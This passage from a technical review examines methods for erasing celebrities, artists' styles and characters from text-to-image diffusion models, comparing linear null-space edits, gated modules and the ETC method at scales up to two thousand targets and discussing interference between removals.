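UCE avoids the deadlock with a compromise. The last column of the table shows its solution when the retained list contains Murray and both coordinate axes with equal weight.

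| Concept | Before | Plain edit | Murray held fixed | UCE with the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton (target) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Murray (retained) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.56, 0.84) |
| "A person" (replacement) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) | (0.14, 0.86) |

Murray moves less than under the plain edit, but Clinton gets only 40% of the way to the replacement. A real model has 768 dimensions, which leave far more room, so a developer can easily protect both one neighbour and the replacement. Protecting a closer neighbour still requires a larger edit. Holding one neighbour fixed multiplies the edit's size by 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Clinton and Murray are 37 degrees apart in the example. At 10 degrees, the factor would be 5.8.

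The geometry also implies that an edit should do little damage if no retained concept is close to the target. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to remove ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, one at a time and without naming anything to retain. On average, an image classifier recognised the removed object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. It recognised the other objects in 79.8%, slightly more than before. With ESD-u, the figures were 12.6% and 63.2%. But churches and golf balls are much easier to tell apart than two actors are, so this is weak evidence that UCE can safely remove a celebrity.

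### Protection as a null space

*SPEED* generalizes the edit that held Murray fixed. The null space of the retained concepts is the set of directions at right angles to all their embeddings. In the example, this is the line through the origin and (0.6, −0.8), and the strength x − (4/3)y depends only on an embedding's component along that line.

To find the null space in a real model, the method puts the retained embeddings in a matrix C as columns and computes the singular value decomposition of CCᵀ. This gives perpendicular directions, each with a number that measures how much the retained embeddings use it. The directions with a value of zero span the null space. The method uses these directions to build a projection P, which removes every other component of an embedding, and applies DP to the weights instead of D. For each retained embedding c, Pc is zero, so DPc is zero whatever D is.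 The method then only has to choose a D that moves the targets, with a penalty on the size of the edit.

The number of dimensions left for editing is the embedding's dimension minus the number of independent directions among the retained embeddings (the rank of C). It shrinks as the list of retained embeddings grows. If a target's embedding is a linear combination of retained ones, the projection reduces it to zero and the edit has no effect on it.

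The paper also includes a proof that UCE, unlike null-space editing, always leaves some error on the retained concepts. The proof as stated is too general, because its assumptions allow the retained concepts' embeddings to all be at right angles to the targets' embeddings, and in that case UCE leaves the retained concepts unchanged. The conclusion is usually right for names whose embeddings overlap, as Murray's movement in the last column of the table illustrates.

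With a long retained list, exact protection leaves too little room to remove anything. AlphaEdit, an earlier null-space method for language models, treats directions that the retained concepts use only slightly as unused, which lets those concepts move a little. *SPEED* shortens the list instead. It first computes an edit with no retained list, measures how far this would move each retained concept, and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts. It also holds fixed the embeddings of the empty prompt and of the marker that starts every prompt, which generation always uses.

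The researchers tested these steps by removing Van Gogh's style and comparing pictures in four other painters' styles before and after the edit. The basic null-space method gave an average FID of 50.43, where lower means less change. Fixing the two common embeddings reduced the average to 48.17, filtering the list to the concepts most at risk reduced it to 38.02, and the full method reduced it to 29.35. The shorter list therefore preserved the other painters' styles better than the longer one.

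If every embedding in a prompt is on the list and the null space is exact, the edited model computes the same keys and values as before and draws the same picture from the same starting noise. But this guarantee covers only the listed embeddings and their combinations, as Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. If Bill Murray isn't on the list, the model's pictures of him may change. Even if he is, Seo and colleagues note that a word's embedding varies with the sentence around it, so protecting the bare name may not fully protect "Bill Murray waiting for a bus". The small changes to unlisted concepts can also add up as a company makes more edits.

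In practice, a long list of concepts to retain can also protect concepts that aren't on it. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to remove ten artists, then looked at 100 others who were neither removed nor on the retained list. The model's images in those 100 artists' styles hardly changed once the retained list had at least 500 names. That is reassuring for a developer who can't list everyone, but if the edit had to leave 500 independent embeddings exactly fixed, they would take up 500 of the embedding space's 768 dimensions.

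### The case against linear edits

All of these edits are linear, so if an embedding is a mixture of two others, its output after the edit is the same mixture of their new outputs. In the example, Murray's embedding is 0.8 times Clinton's plus 0.6 times the embedding of "a person". Changing Clinton's output therefore changes Murray's too, unless the output for "a person" also changes to compensate.

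Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, build on this to argue against relying on linear edits. They first show that the size of DE, where E contains the embeddings of the prompt's words, limits how much a cross-attention layer's output can change. DE must therefore be large for the target, or the picture will hardly change, but should be as small as possible for retained concepts.

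They then ask how small it can be on average. They model the embeddings of retained concepts as clusters, each with a centre μ and a spread σ² that is the same in every direction. For a single cluster and a single word with embedding e, the result is:

average of ‖De‖² = σ²‖D‖² + ‖Dμ‖²

Null-space editing can reduce the second term to zero by protecting the cluster's centre, but this makes D larger, which increases the first term. In the two-dimensional example, the average damage to a cluster around Murray is 2σ² + 1.28 with the plain edit and 5.56σ² when his exact embedding is protected. Since σ² measures how much his name's embedding varies from one prompt to another, protecting him reduces the average damage if that variation is below 0.36 and increases it if the variation is above 0.36.

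This argument shows a trade-off, but it doesn't prove that linear edits must fail. Its first step gives only an upper limit on how much a retained concept changes, so the actual change may be much smaller. The assumption that embeddings spread equally in all directions is also doubtful. Seo and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, placed names in thousands of sentences and found that each name's embeddings varied in only a few directions. A linear edit may be able to avoid those directions. The null-space method, which is also linear, has removed 100 celebrities while keeping most others recognisable. The argument is more convincing for thousands of names, when the targets and their neighbours take up most of the available dimensions.

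### Gates, and how to delete them

Lee and colleagues' solution is to apply the edit only when the prompt contains the target. They multiply D's contribution by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the prompt. A perfect gate would be 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, so retained concepts wouldn't change at all. They say a perfect gate is not feasible, so they train an approximate one.

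The gate has to depend on the surrounding words, because "Bill" should open it when followed by "Clinton" but not when followed by "Murray". The module uses attention to combine information from all the words in the prompt, compares the result with a learned vector, and converts the match into a gate value for each word. Each target has its own gate and its own small edit. With several targets, only the edit with the highest gate value applies to a given word, so the edits don't accumulate as they do in a single matrix. Each target adds less than 0.01% to the number of parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

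Lee and colleagues tested the gate by removing 50 celebrities with and without it. Without the gate, a celebrity detector recognised 9.83% of the targets and 83.96% of the retained celebrities. With the gate, it recognised 0.37% and 88.26%. These results support the theory, although the version without a gate was a reduced form of their own module, not a null-space edit.

The gate also depends on a good list of retained concepts. During training, the researchers penalise any change to the output for listed concepts similar to the target. When they kept the gate but left out this penalty, recognition of the retained celebrities fell to 72.54%. A gate can be too narrow and miss a slightly altered prompt for the target. To prevent this, the researchers repeatedly search for changes to the target's embedding that bring the person back, then retrain the module to block them.

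*Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a gate to the image embeddings instead of the prompt embeddings, so the method can remove only the part of the image that shows the target, even if a concept the model should keep appears beside it.

A gate's disadvantage is that it must remain a separate part of the model. Without a gate, a developer can add D to W and publish a single matrix of the original size. A gated edit changes with every prompt, so no fixed matrix can replace it. Seo and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can delete the module and restore the target, and that the modules take longer to run as more concepts are removed. As with a filter, deletion is a problem only once the weights are public.

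Seo and colleagues try to make the module impossible to remove without ruining the model. They add noise to the weights that process the text embeddings, mostly in the directions that the targets use, and then train the module to compensate, so that the model no longer produces normal pictures without it. This would stop a user who only deletes the module, but a more determined user could try to repair the weights with further training. If the original model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, the user could copy the original weights back, which would also undo a linear edit.

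## Experiments on scale, from ten names to two thousand

In theory, clean removal gets harder as the list of names grows. Researchers have tested this with about ten, a hundred and two thousand targets. In each test they knew all the targets in advance and removed them together, which is easier than removing them one at a time as requests arrive. Nearly all the figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. The tests with up to 100 celebrities mostly reuse the names that Lu and colleagues chose for MACE.

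### Ten celebrities

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain the text encoder and freeze the rest of the model. This changes the prompt's embeddings, whereas cross-attention edits change what the denoiser does with them. For each celebrity, they use ten prompts that contain the name and pair each one with five similar prompts that don't. They train a small classifier to detect from the embeddings which prompts contained the name, while training the encoder to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the embeddings of the nameless prompts close to their original values. Training takes seconds.

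The method relies on the fact that the denoiser receives nothing of the prompt except its embeddings. Let p be the chance that a prompt with the name produces the celebrity, and q the same chance for a nameless prompt. Let g be the largest gap that any classifier could achieve between the share of named prompts it flags and the share of nameless ones. Then:

p ≤ q + g

q is close to zero from the start, so an encoder that brings g down to zero also brings p close to zero. The inequality puts no limit on the damage to other people.

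Farashah and colleagues removed one, five and ten celebrities. Each time, a celebrity detector recognised fewer than 1% of the targets. It recognised 100 retained celebrities in 89.8% of pictures before any edit, 89.7% after one removal and 82.6% after ten, which is a substantial loss for so few names. The penalty covers only the nameless prompts, so the training does not directly preserve the model's ability to depict other celebrities.

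The choice of names may also affect the results. All ten targets, from Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway, have first names beginning with A because the test takes them from an alphabetical list. Amy Adams is a target, while the list of people to retain includes Amy Poehler, Amy Schumer and Amy Winehouse. An average over 100 people could hide heavy losses among the few who share a first name with a target. The single-target test removed Melania Trump, who is not among the ten, so the comparison between one and ten targets also involves different people.

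In the same test, the gated method from *Localized Concept Erasure*, which adds a separate module for each target, did better on the retained celebrities, keeping their recognition close to the original level. Its erase-and-retain score was slightly higher than TEA's at five and ten targets, but it left 5.2% of the targets recognisable and made generation about 20% slower. It was also much weaker against attackers who used the weights to optimise a prompt. One such attack succeeded in 38% of attempts, compared with 4% for TEA.

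ESD's target accuracy was low partly because only 66% to 74% of the pictures it generated for removed celebrities contained a detectable face. With TEA, at least 96.8% did, so users still got a picture of a person.

### A hundred celebrities

When Lu and colleagues published MACE in 2024, existing methods typically handled fewer than five targets at once. MACE first edits the keys and values of the words around a name, so that "walking" in "Bill Clinton walking" no longer carries traces of Clinton. For each name, it then trains a small add-on to the weights that weakens the name's connection to the parts of the picture where the person would appear. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a vague face turns into a particular person. Finally, a least-squares calculation merges the hundred add-ons into one set of weights.

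Focusing on later steps improved both the removal of targets and the retention of other celebrities. Without that focus, the detector recognised 18.7% of the 100 targets and 61.8% of the 100 retained celebrities. With it, the figures were 4.3% and 84.6%, compared with 96.5% and 93.9% for the unedited model. The combined score still fell when the number of targets rose from ten to 100, and the researchers warned that this trend could limit the removal of thousands.

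*SPEED*, which uses null-space editing, compares five methods on 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. The table below shows three of the methods. In each cell, the first figure is the share of pictures in which the detector still recognised a target, and the second is the share in which it recognised a retained celebrity. For the unedited model, the second figure was 89.7%.

| Method | 10 targets | 50 targets | 100 targets | Time for 100 |
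|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.2% / 71.2% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 20.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 1.6% / 87.7% | 3.4% / 84.3% | 4.8% / 80.2% | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 1.8% / 89.1% | 3.5% / 88.5% | 5.9% / 85.5% | 5 seconds |

UCE removes every target, but at 100 names it also removes most of the other celebrities. SPEED and MACE get steadily worse at both removing targets and preserving other celebrities, but neither collapses. After 100 removals, SPEED keeps 95% of its original accuracy on the celebrities it is meant to preserve, and MACE keeps 89%. SPEED's main advantage is that it recomputes the edit in five seconds, so a developer can easily try several versions.

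However, SPEED's retained accuracy probably overstates how well it preserves the people it wasn't meant to erase. The 100 celebrities in the test appear to be the same 100 that the edit was set up to protect, so the result doesn't show what happened to anyone else.

SPEED did much worse in a later test by Seo and colleagues. After 50 celebrities were removed, the detector recognised only 73.8% of the retained ones, compared with 88.5% in SPEED's own test. MACE scored almost the same in both tests, at 84.6% and 84.3%, so SPEED's drop is probably not due to a harder test.

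The settings may explain more of the difference. Null-space editing needs a threshold below which it treats a direction as unused by the retained concepts. *SPEED* sets this threshold at 0.0001 for large numbers of celebrities and uses 0.1 only for smaller tasks. Seo and colleagues report a singular-value threshold of 0.1 for SPEED. If this is the same setting, their version could change directions that the retained celebrities depend on.

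### A method for two thousand names

Seo and colleagues call their own method Erasing Thousands of Concepts (ETC). In the test with 50 celebrities, it left 0.24% of the targets recognisable and 89.4% of the celebrities meant to be retained, close to the unedited model's 90.9%. ETC differs from the linear edits in how it represents a name, what it replaces the name with and how it applies the change.

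Most methods represent a name with a single embedding or a handful of them. ETC puts each name into 2,582 sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "When the bells of the temple rang, Chris Evans knelt in prayer", and collects the embedding of the name's last token from each. It compresses these embeddings to 32 dimensions and fits them with a mixture of four Student's t-distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal distribution but give more weight to values far from the centre.

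The t-distribution's heavy tails help ETC decide which embeddings belong to a name. When the researchers fitted normal distributions to "Emma Watson", even embeddings from the improbable outer regions produced clear pictures of her. With t-distributions, the likeness faded as the probability fell. ETC can therefore target the probable region and leave the improbable region unchanged. In the test with 50 celebrities, normal distributions left 9.0% of the targets recognisable.

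This also removes the need for a list of retained concepts. The method protects embeddings taken from the edge of each target's own distribution, along with random noise that stands in for everything else. A wider boundary removes targets more thoroughly but does more damage to retained concepts. A boundary enclosing 70% of the distribution left 2.3% of the 50 celebrities recognisable, while one enclosing 99.9% left 0.2% but cut retained accuracy to 82.5%. The researchers chose 90% for this test and 80% for the one with two thousand targets.

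### A blend of three other people

ETC replaces the target concept with a blend of three other entities instead of a general term such as "a person". For Chris Evans, it blends Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. To choose the three, the method finds the candidate most similar to the target among those below a similarity limit, then adds that candidate's two nearest neighbours. It rejects the trio if their embeddings are too spread out, because such a blend could produce poor pictures.

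ETC then looks for the map of the form z → Az + b that moves the target's distribution as close as possible to the combined distribution of the three. It measures closeness with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A more flexible map could match the combined distribution exactly, but each picture would tend to look like one of the three. The simple map can't match three separate clusters, so its outputs fall somewhere between them and show an unfamiliar face.

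Blending three replacement people doesn't improve ETC's scores. With a single replacement, ETC left the same 0.24% of targets recognisable and kept slightly more of the retained celebrities, at 89.6%. With ten, it left 3.9% of targets recognisable. The researchers chose three because they wanted an anonymous result. That is sensible for a company facing likeness claims, since a model that drew Tom Cruise whenever someone asked for Chris Evans would give Cruise a reason to complain. Their only evidence that the blended faces are anonymous is a set of example pictures.

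### The module and the damaged weights

A separate module applies these changes. It is a mixture of experts, which consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects some of them for each embedding and combines their outputs. For the largest test, the module has 16 experts, of which the router uses 12 at a time, and adds 75 million parameters, or 7.6% of the model's size.

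Training pursues the same two aims as UCE. Let m be the module, W the weights that process the text embeddings, t a target embedding, t* its position after the map, and a an embedding to protect. The module learns to minimise:

‖W(t + m(t)) − Wt*‖² + λ‖W(a + m(a)) − Wa‖²

Here λ sets the balance between the two aims. Because m is not linear, it can change one embedding a lot and a neighbouring one very little. With 50 targets, a linear module of equal size left 7.9% recognisable. A non-linear network left 5.7% without a gate and 0.5% with one, and the mixture of experts left 0.24%, so most of the improvement came from the gate. The experts may matter more with two thousand varied targets, but the researchers made this comparison only with 50 celebrities.

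Seo and colleagues damage the weights underneath the module and train the module to compensate, to stop users from deleting it. They replace W with W + αEPᵀ, where the columns of P are the directions that the targets' embeddings use most, E is a random matrix and α sets the amount of noise. When they removed the module, the detector recognised only 7.2% of the retained celebrities, compared with 89.4% with the module in place, so the model was nearly useless for drawing people without it.

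The noise has to be strong enough to ruin the pictures but weak enough for the module to repair. At ten times the chosen strength, retained accuracy with the module fell to 85.2%, and at a hundred times it fell to almost zero.

### Results for 2,072 targets

In their largest test, Seo and colleagues removed 949 celebrities, 693 artists' styles and 430 characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4. These add up to 2,072, the total they give on their project page and when describing the design. They give 2,079 when introducing the results, which is probably a slip. To see whether the removal had affected anything else, they also tested 325 celebrities, 430 styles and 279 characters that they had not removed.

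A celebrity detector can't recognise a painter's style or a cartoon character, so 203 people judged the pictures instead. Each person judged 40 pairs, 8,120 in total. The first picture in each pair came from the original model and the second from an edited one. Participants did not know which editing method had produced the second picture or whether its subject was a target. They answered whether the edited picture still showed the concept and whether its quality had dropped.

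The table gives the share of "yes" answers to the question about the concept, with targets before the slash and retained concepts after it. The first row is for SAFREE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings during generation without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Celebrities | Artists' styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 87.9% / 90.1% | 83.1% / 86.6% | 84.6% / 84.3% |
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% | 25.4% / 24.0% | 20.7% / 14.0% |
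| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% | 14.3% / 19.4% | 9.8% / 12.7% |
| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% | 31.0% / 31.7% | 16.2% / 16.2% |
| Gates by Lee and colleagues | 16.4% / 54.4% | 22.4% / 60.0% | 11.5% / 43.0% |
| ETC | 9.9% / 68.8% | 13.0% / 71.9% | 13.0% / 71.9% |

At this scale, the three linear edits, UCE, SPEED and MACE, no longer distinguish targets from everything else. SPEED's edited model kept 21.6% of the celebrities it was supposed to remove and 21.7% of those it was supposed to keep. This may be unavoidable for a linear edit with so many targets. If the 2,072 targets cover all 768 dimensions of the embedding space, moving each one exactly to its replacement determines the entire edit, so it can't be adjusted to protect the celebrities it was supposed to keep.

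The comparison is still not entirely fair to the linear methods, because Seo and colleagues had to choose settings for methods that other researchers had designed for 100 targets or fewer. The doubt about SPEED's threshold also applies here. But all three linear methods failed in the same way, and the two methods with non-linear modules retained concepts better. Together, these results support the theory more strongly than any one of them would alone.

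ETC's erase-and-retain scores are 0.780 for celebrities, 0.787 for styles and 0.787 for characters, while the gates score 0.659, 0.677 and 0.579. Characters are the only group in which ETC did not remove the most targets. Participants still saw the character in 13.0% of ETC's pictures, compared with 9.8% for SPEED and 11.5% for the gates. Each of these percentages probably rests on about 200 judgments, which gives a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the order could easily be due to chance. Picture quality also had lower approval for removed characters (81.4%) than for removed celebrities (89.5%). ETC's figures for styles and characters match to three decimal places on both measures, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

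The loss of concepts that should have been retained is a greater concern. ETC kept 68.8% of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, compared with 90.1% for SAFREE, which barely changed the model's output. The usual measures of general quality did not show this loss. On captions of everyday scenes, ETC had an FID of 13.96 and a CLIP score of 31.28, practically the same as the original model's. MACE's FID was 88.34, which shows that it damaged ordinary pictures too.

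ETC needs little computing time for its scale. Preparing the data took 5.6 hours on one GPU and training took 2.8, although the paper gives the total as 7.4. MACE needed 81 hours and the gates needed 242. Generating each picture takes 6.2 seconds with ETC, 5.6 with MACE, whose edits are part of the weights, and 7.0 with the gates.

Seo and colleagues also removed 515 targets from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer and larger model. Participants still saw the target in 23.1% of celebrity pictures, 28.1% of style pictures and 11.7% of character pictures. For celebrities and styles, that is more than twice the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a quarter as many targets. The retained figures were similar, between 69% and 74%. The paper gives a combined score of 0.616 for styles, but its percentages produce 0.729. Even with that correction, the result suggests that success on the older model may not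 carry over to newer ones.

### How far the judgments can be trusted

The study's 8,120 judgments cover six methods, or about 1,350 each if the split was even. There are 3,106 names between the targets and the retained concepts, so for any one method, more than half of the names received no judgment. The results are good estimates of an average, but they can't show that a method has removed a particular person.

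If the failures behind ETC's 9.9% for celebrities are concentrated in the same people, the model can still reliably generate about 94 of the 949. If the failures are spread evenly, a user who generated ten pictures of any removed celebrity would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one that showed the person.

A vision-language model also judged the same pool of pictures. It too ranked ETC first, but it found that ETC had kept 96% of the retained celebrities, while the human judges put the figure at 69%. People may have answered "no" when a face had changed slightly from the original picture. In the automatic results for styles, the paper gives the gates a combined score of 0.74, but applying the formula to the percentages beside that score gives 0.86, almost level with ETC's 0.87.

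Neither the detector nor the human evaluation matches the test a court would apply, which is whether people recognise someone. In the smaller experiments, a target counts as removed if the detector's top match is someone else, even if the right name ranks second. Seo and colleagues set a stricter rule for retained celebrities, who count only if the detector's confidence is at least 90%. The human evaluation comes closer to the legal test, but participants compared the edited picture with the original model's version, so they could spot or miss a resemblance without knowing the real person.

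The results also depend on how well the model could originally draw each entity. Lu and colleagues picked celebrities whose generated portraits the detector recognised with over 99% accuracy, which makes their removal meaningful. The larger test had no comparable filter. Its celebrities came from the 2,306 people the detector can identify, its styles from a list of 1,734 that Gandikota and colleagues had used, and its characters from a list of 1,016 that a language model had written. Two of the retained characters are called simply "Viper" and "Dream", and a prompt for "a front pose render of dream" may never have produced the character.

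If the original model drew a generic face for a little-known actor, any change to that face could count as a successful removal, even though there was no likeness to remove. If the actor was meant to be retained, the same change would count as damage. The test mixes entities the model could reproduce well with others it may hardly have been able to reproduce, which could raise or lower the averages.

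### Two thousand compared with the number of possible claims

Two thousand is far more than any earlier experiment in this line attempted, but many more people and companies could ask for a restriction. The American and Danish likeness bills would cover every individual, famous or not. The 2,072 targets include no brands or product designs, and a third of them are artists' styles, which leaves 1,379 people and characters. For another experiment, *SPEED* collected fictional characters whose Wikipedia pages had at least 500,000 views between 2020 and 2023. It found 1,352, about three times as many characters as ETC removed.

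A company would not have to remove everyone who has a right to ask, because an image model can't draw most people from their names. The number of removals needed depends on how many entities a particular model can draw recognisably, which none of these experiments measured. That number is probably higher for newer models trained on more pictures, but the largest of these tests on a newer model stopped at 515.

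## Experiments on interference between removals

The experiments with up to 2,072 targets removed all of them in one step. When requests arrive over several months, a single removal can damage retained concepts that resemble its target, and interference can also build up over a series of removals.

### Damage from a single removal

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts in which each target has close neighbours, such as tigers for cats, guppies for goldfish and Cézanne for Van Gogh. The researchers removed one target at a time from Stable Diffusion with five methods, then used CLIP to check whether the neighbours were still recognisable.

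Interference was greatest among painters' styles. Before any edit, CLIP recognised the styles of painters similar to the target in 69.0% of pictures. After the edit, the figure was 61.0% with UCE, 49.2% with MACE, 40.3% with ESD and 22.8% with Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. CLIP recognised visually similar objects in 85.0% of pictures before any edit, and in about 65% after editing with every method except UCE. With UCE the figure was 82.7%, but UCE also left the target recognisable in 41.8% of pictures, so part of its apparent precision comes from weak removal.

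The obvious remedy is to put the neighbours on the retained list. Amara and colleagues removed "cat" while adding similar animals to the list one by one. Pictures of those animals improved, though they still had more distortions than before the edit, and the model gradually started producing cats again. This fits the geometry of linear edits, in which each protected neighbour further limits how far the edit can move the target, so protecting every neighbour may end up protecting the target too.

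### Why faces are a hard case

EraseBench covers objects and painting styles but not celebrities' faces, where interference is probably worse. All faces have the same basic structure, so much of what a model has learned about Bruce Lee it also uses to generate Tom Cruise. AdaVD, which works during generation, subtracts the direction of the target name's value vector from the prompt's values. This also removes some of what the model has learned about faces in general.

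Upman and colleagues propose a correction called CARE. They record the values of a few retained concepts (six by default) as the rows of a matrix B, and replace the target's value t with a different direction:

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

M is the number of retained concepts, and γ is a setting the developer chooses. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the retained concepts use heavily and leaves the parts that distinguish the target.

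Suppose that values had only two coordinates, "face" and "Bruce Lee", with Lee at (1, 1) and every other person at (1, 0). Subtracting Lee's direction at full strength moves another person to (0.5, −0.5), which halves their "face" coordinate. With γ = 0.2, CARE's direction is (0.83, 5), which points almost entirely along the "Bruce Lee" coordinate. Subtracting it moves the other person to (0.97, −0.16) and Lee to (0.81, −0.14), so both keep most of their "face" coordinate and Lee loses the "Bruce Lee" coordinate that identified him.

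The table shows the effect of removing Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Bruce Lee column gives the CLIP score, which was 30.77 before the edit and should fall. The other columns give the FID between images generated before and after the edit, which should stay low.

| Method | Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 25.04 | 74.80 | 68.83 | 75.05 | 71.20 |
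| AdaVD | 20.67 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 18.42 | 3.29 | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.89 |

CARE removes Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD and changes Cruise less than half as much. However, these figures measure how much the pictures change, and a changed picture can still show the right person. For example, Hathaway's FID under MACE was 75.05, but her CLIP score was 31.91, almost the same as the original 31.96. The researchers also took the figures for MACE and AdaVD from an earlier evaluation rather than rerunning the methods.

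Melania Trump was harder to separate from the others. CARE reduced her CLIP score from 29.80 to 21.90, a smaller drop than Lee's, and changed Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did. The setting γ controls the trade-off between removing one person and preserving the others. With γ lowered to 0.05, CARE protected the retained people so strongly that it hardly removed Lee, whose score stayed at 29.99. Choosing retained concepts closely related to Lee also weakened his removal, much as the extra animals brought back the cat in EraseBench.

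### Predicting who will suffer

A developer could protect the right people more easily if it knew in advance whom a removal would damage, but the table suggests that this is hard to predict. Cruise and Lee are both male actors, which might explain why Cruise changed more than the three women when AdaVD removed Lee, but it would not explain why he also changed most when AdaVD removed Marilyn Monroe.

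Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested prediction on a much larger scale. They separately removed each of 100 people, taken from a public collection of news photographs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using UCE and two methods that train the model. After every removal they generated pictures of all 100 people, so each method had 9,900 pairs of a removed person and a retained one. They did the same for 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene.

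Similarity did not reliably predict the damage across methods and subjects, whether it was measured from the names, the pictures, the model's internal activity or shared attributes such as occupation. In one of the more predictable cases, involving scenes, the correlation was −0.278, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in damage. The scene most similar to the target was among the five most damaged in 56 of 100 removals, compared with about five expected by chance, but the result for people was weaker.

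Some of the damage makes sense in hindsight. When the researchers replaced George W. Bush with "kid", pictures of Tony Blair, who was in office at about the same time, got worse, but pictures of Arnold Schwarzenegger did not. The researchers found no broader pattern when they sorted the people by nationality and popularity.

For people and scenes, the experiment mistakenly used different random seeds for the pictures from before and after each removal, which made the measurements noisier and may have hidden part of the pattern. This mistake can't fully explain why damage was hard to predict, because the researchers corrected it for dog breeds, and damage there was still harder to predict than for scenes.

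Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a much clearer pattern after removing the style "Abstractionism". The closer another style's text embedding was to the target's, the less often a classifier still recognised that style. Their measurements were probably cleaner because their model had been fine-tuned to draw the tested styles and their classifier had been trained to tell them apart. However, they report this pattern for only one target. For people, a developer would do better to test the likely neighbours after each edit than to rely on a similarity score.

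The choice of retained concepts still makes a large difference. Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed "football field" in two runs of one of the training methods. The CLIP score for an indoor tennis court fell by 1.6 points when the retained data contained other sports scenes and by 15.6 points when it contained none.

### Removing one target after another

Lee, Mai and colleagues also removed 12 styles one after another and, in a separate test, 12 kinds of object. They used concept ablation and Sculpting Memory, a newer method that changes only selected weights. Both worked well on the first request. After a few more, the models lost styles and objects that nobody had asked to remove, and after 12 removals one model no longer produced meaningful pictures. Starting again from the original weights and removing the whole list together preserved much more, but training took longer as the list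 grew.

The researchers measured drift, the distance the weights had moved from their original values. Drift grew with each sequential removal but stayed almost constant when they removed the same targets together. Extra training alone does not explain the difference, because sequential removal still moved the weights much further when each method used about 2,100 training steps to remove six targets.

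Drift matters because it limits how much damage an edit can do. If L is the model's error on retained concepts and d is the drift, the change in L is at most about:

‖∇L‖d + ½‖H‖d²

Here ∇L is the slope of the error at the original weights and H is its curvature. This is only an upper limit, so a model can drift far in a harmless direction. But several ways of restricting drift preserved more of the concepts meant to be kept, which supports the explanation.

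For concepts similar to the target, the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Gradient projection gave the best results. It removes the part of each training step that would change the keys and values of similar concepts, which applies the idea behind null-space editing to training.

The researchers found that removals that used the same replacement concept changed the weights in very similar ways, even when the targets differed. They suggest that a shared replacement might confine the changes to one part of the model. It can also make the changes accumulate.

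### How leftover effects add up

Wu and colleagues work out this accumulation for linear edits and use the result to design a method called CEASE. Their derivation starts with a property of the closed-form edit. When it has only one target, the change it makes to the weights is a column of numbers multiplied by a row:

Dᵢ = aᵢbᵢᵀ

For a prompt with embedding c, edit i adds (bᵢ·c)aᵢ to the output. The vector aᵢ sets the direction of the change, and bᵢ determines how strongly the edit responds to c. Ideally bᵢ·c would be zero for everyone except the target, but the method guarantees this only for concepts on the retained list. Every edit slightly changes the output for all other prompts.

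After N edits, the squared size of the total push is:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (bᵢ·c)(bⱼ·c)(aᵢ·aⱼ)

If c is itself a target, Wu and colleagues calculate the leftover effect by subtracting the effect of the edit meant for c from the total, because that part is intentional.

The term aᵢ·aⱼ measures how much two edits push in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 edits pushes an unrelated prompt by one unit. The total is 100 units if they all push the same way, but only 10, the square root of 100, if every direction is at right angles to the others. Celebrity edits probably overlap, because each one pushes the output away from a famous face and toward the same target, "person".

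The replacement adds to the problem in another way. Let r be its embedding, and split c into a part along r and a remainder u at right angles to it, so that c = sr + u. A prompt for a woman on a beach, for example, probably has something in common with "person", so its s is not zero. Each edit's reaction to the prompt then also has two parts:

bᵢ·c = s(bᵢ·r) + bᵢ·u

Putting this into the double sum gives three groups of terms:

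- s² Σᵢ Σⱼ (bᵢ·r)(bⱼ·r)(aᵢ·aⱼ), which comes entirely from the replacement;
- 2s Σᵢ Σⱼ (bᵢ·r)(bⱼ·u)(aᵢ·aⱼ), which mixes the replacement with the remainder;
- Σᵢ Σⱼ (bᵢ·u)(bⱼ·u)(aᵢ·aⱼ), which comes from the remainder alone.

An edit that changes the output for the replacement, even slightly, disturbs every prompt that resembles the replacement. It also changes what later targets turn into. In the two-dimensional example with Bill Clinton, holding Bill Murray fixed moved the output for "a person" to within 14 degrees of Clinton's original output. If the developer then replaced another politician with "a person", the model would draw that politician as someone who resembles Clinton.

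### The two constraints in CEASE

CEASE modifies *SPEED*'s null-space edit by adding the replacement to the short list of embeddings that each edit must leave exactly as they are. *SPEED* already includes the empty prompt in that list. The addition makes bᵢ·r zero, which removes both groups of terms that contain r.

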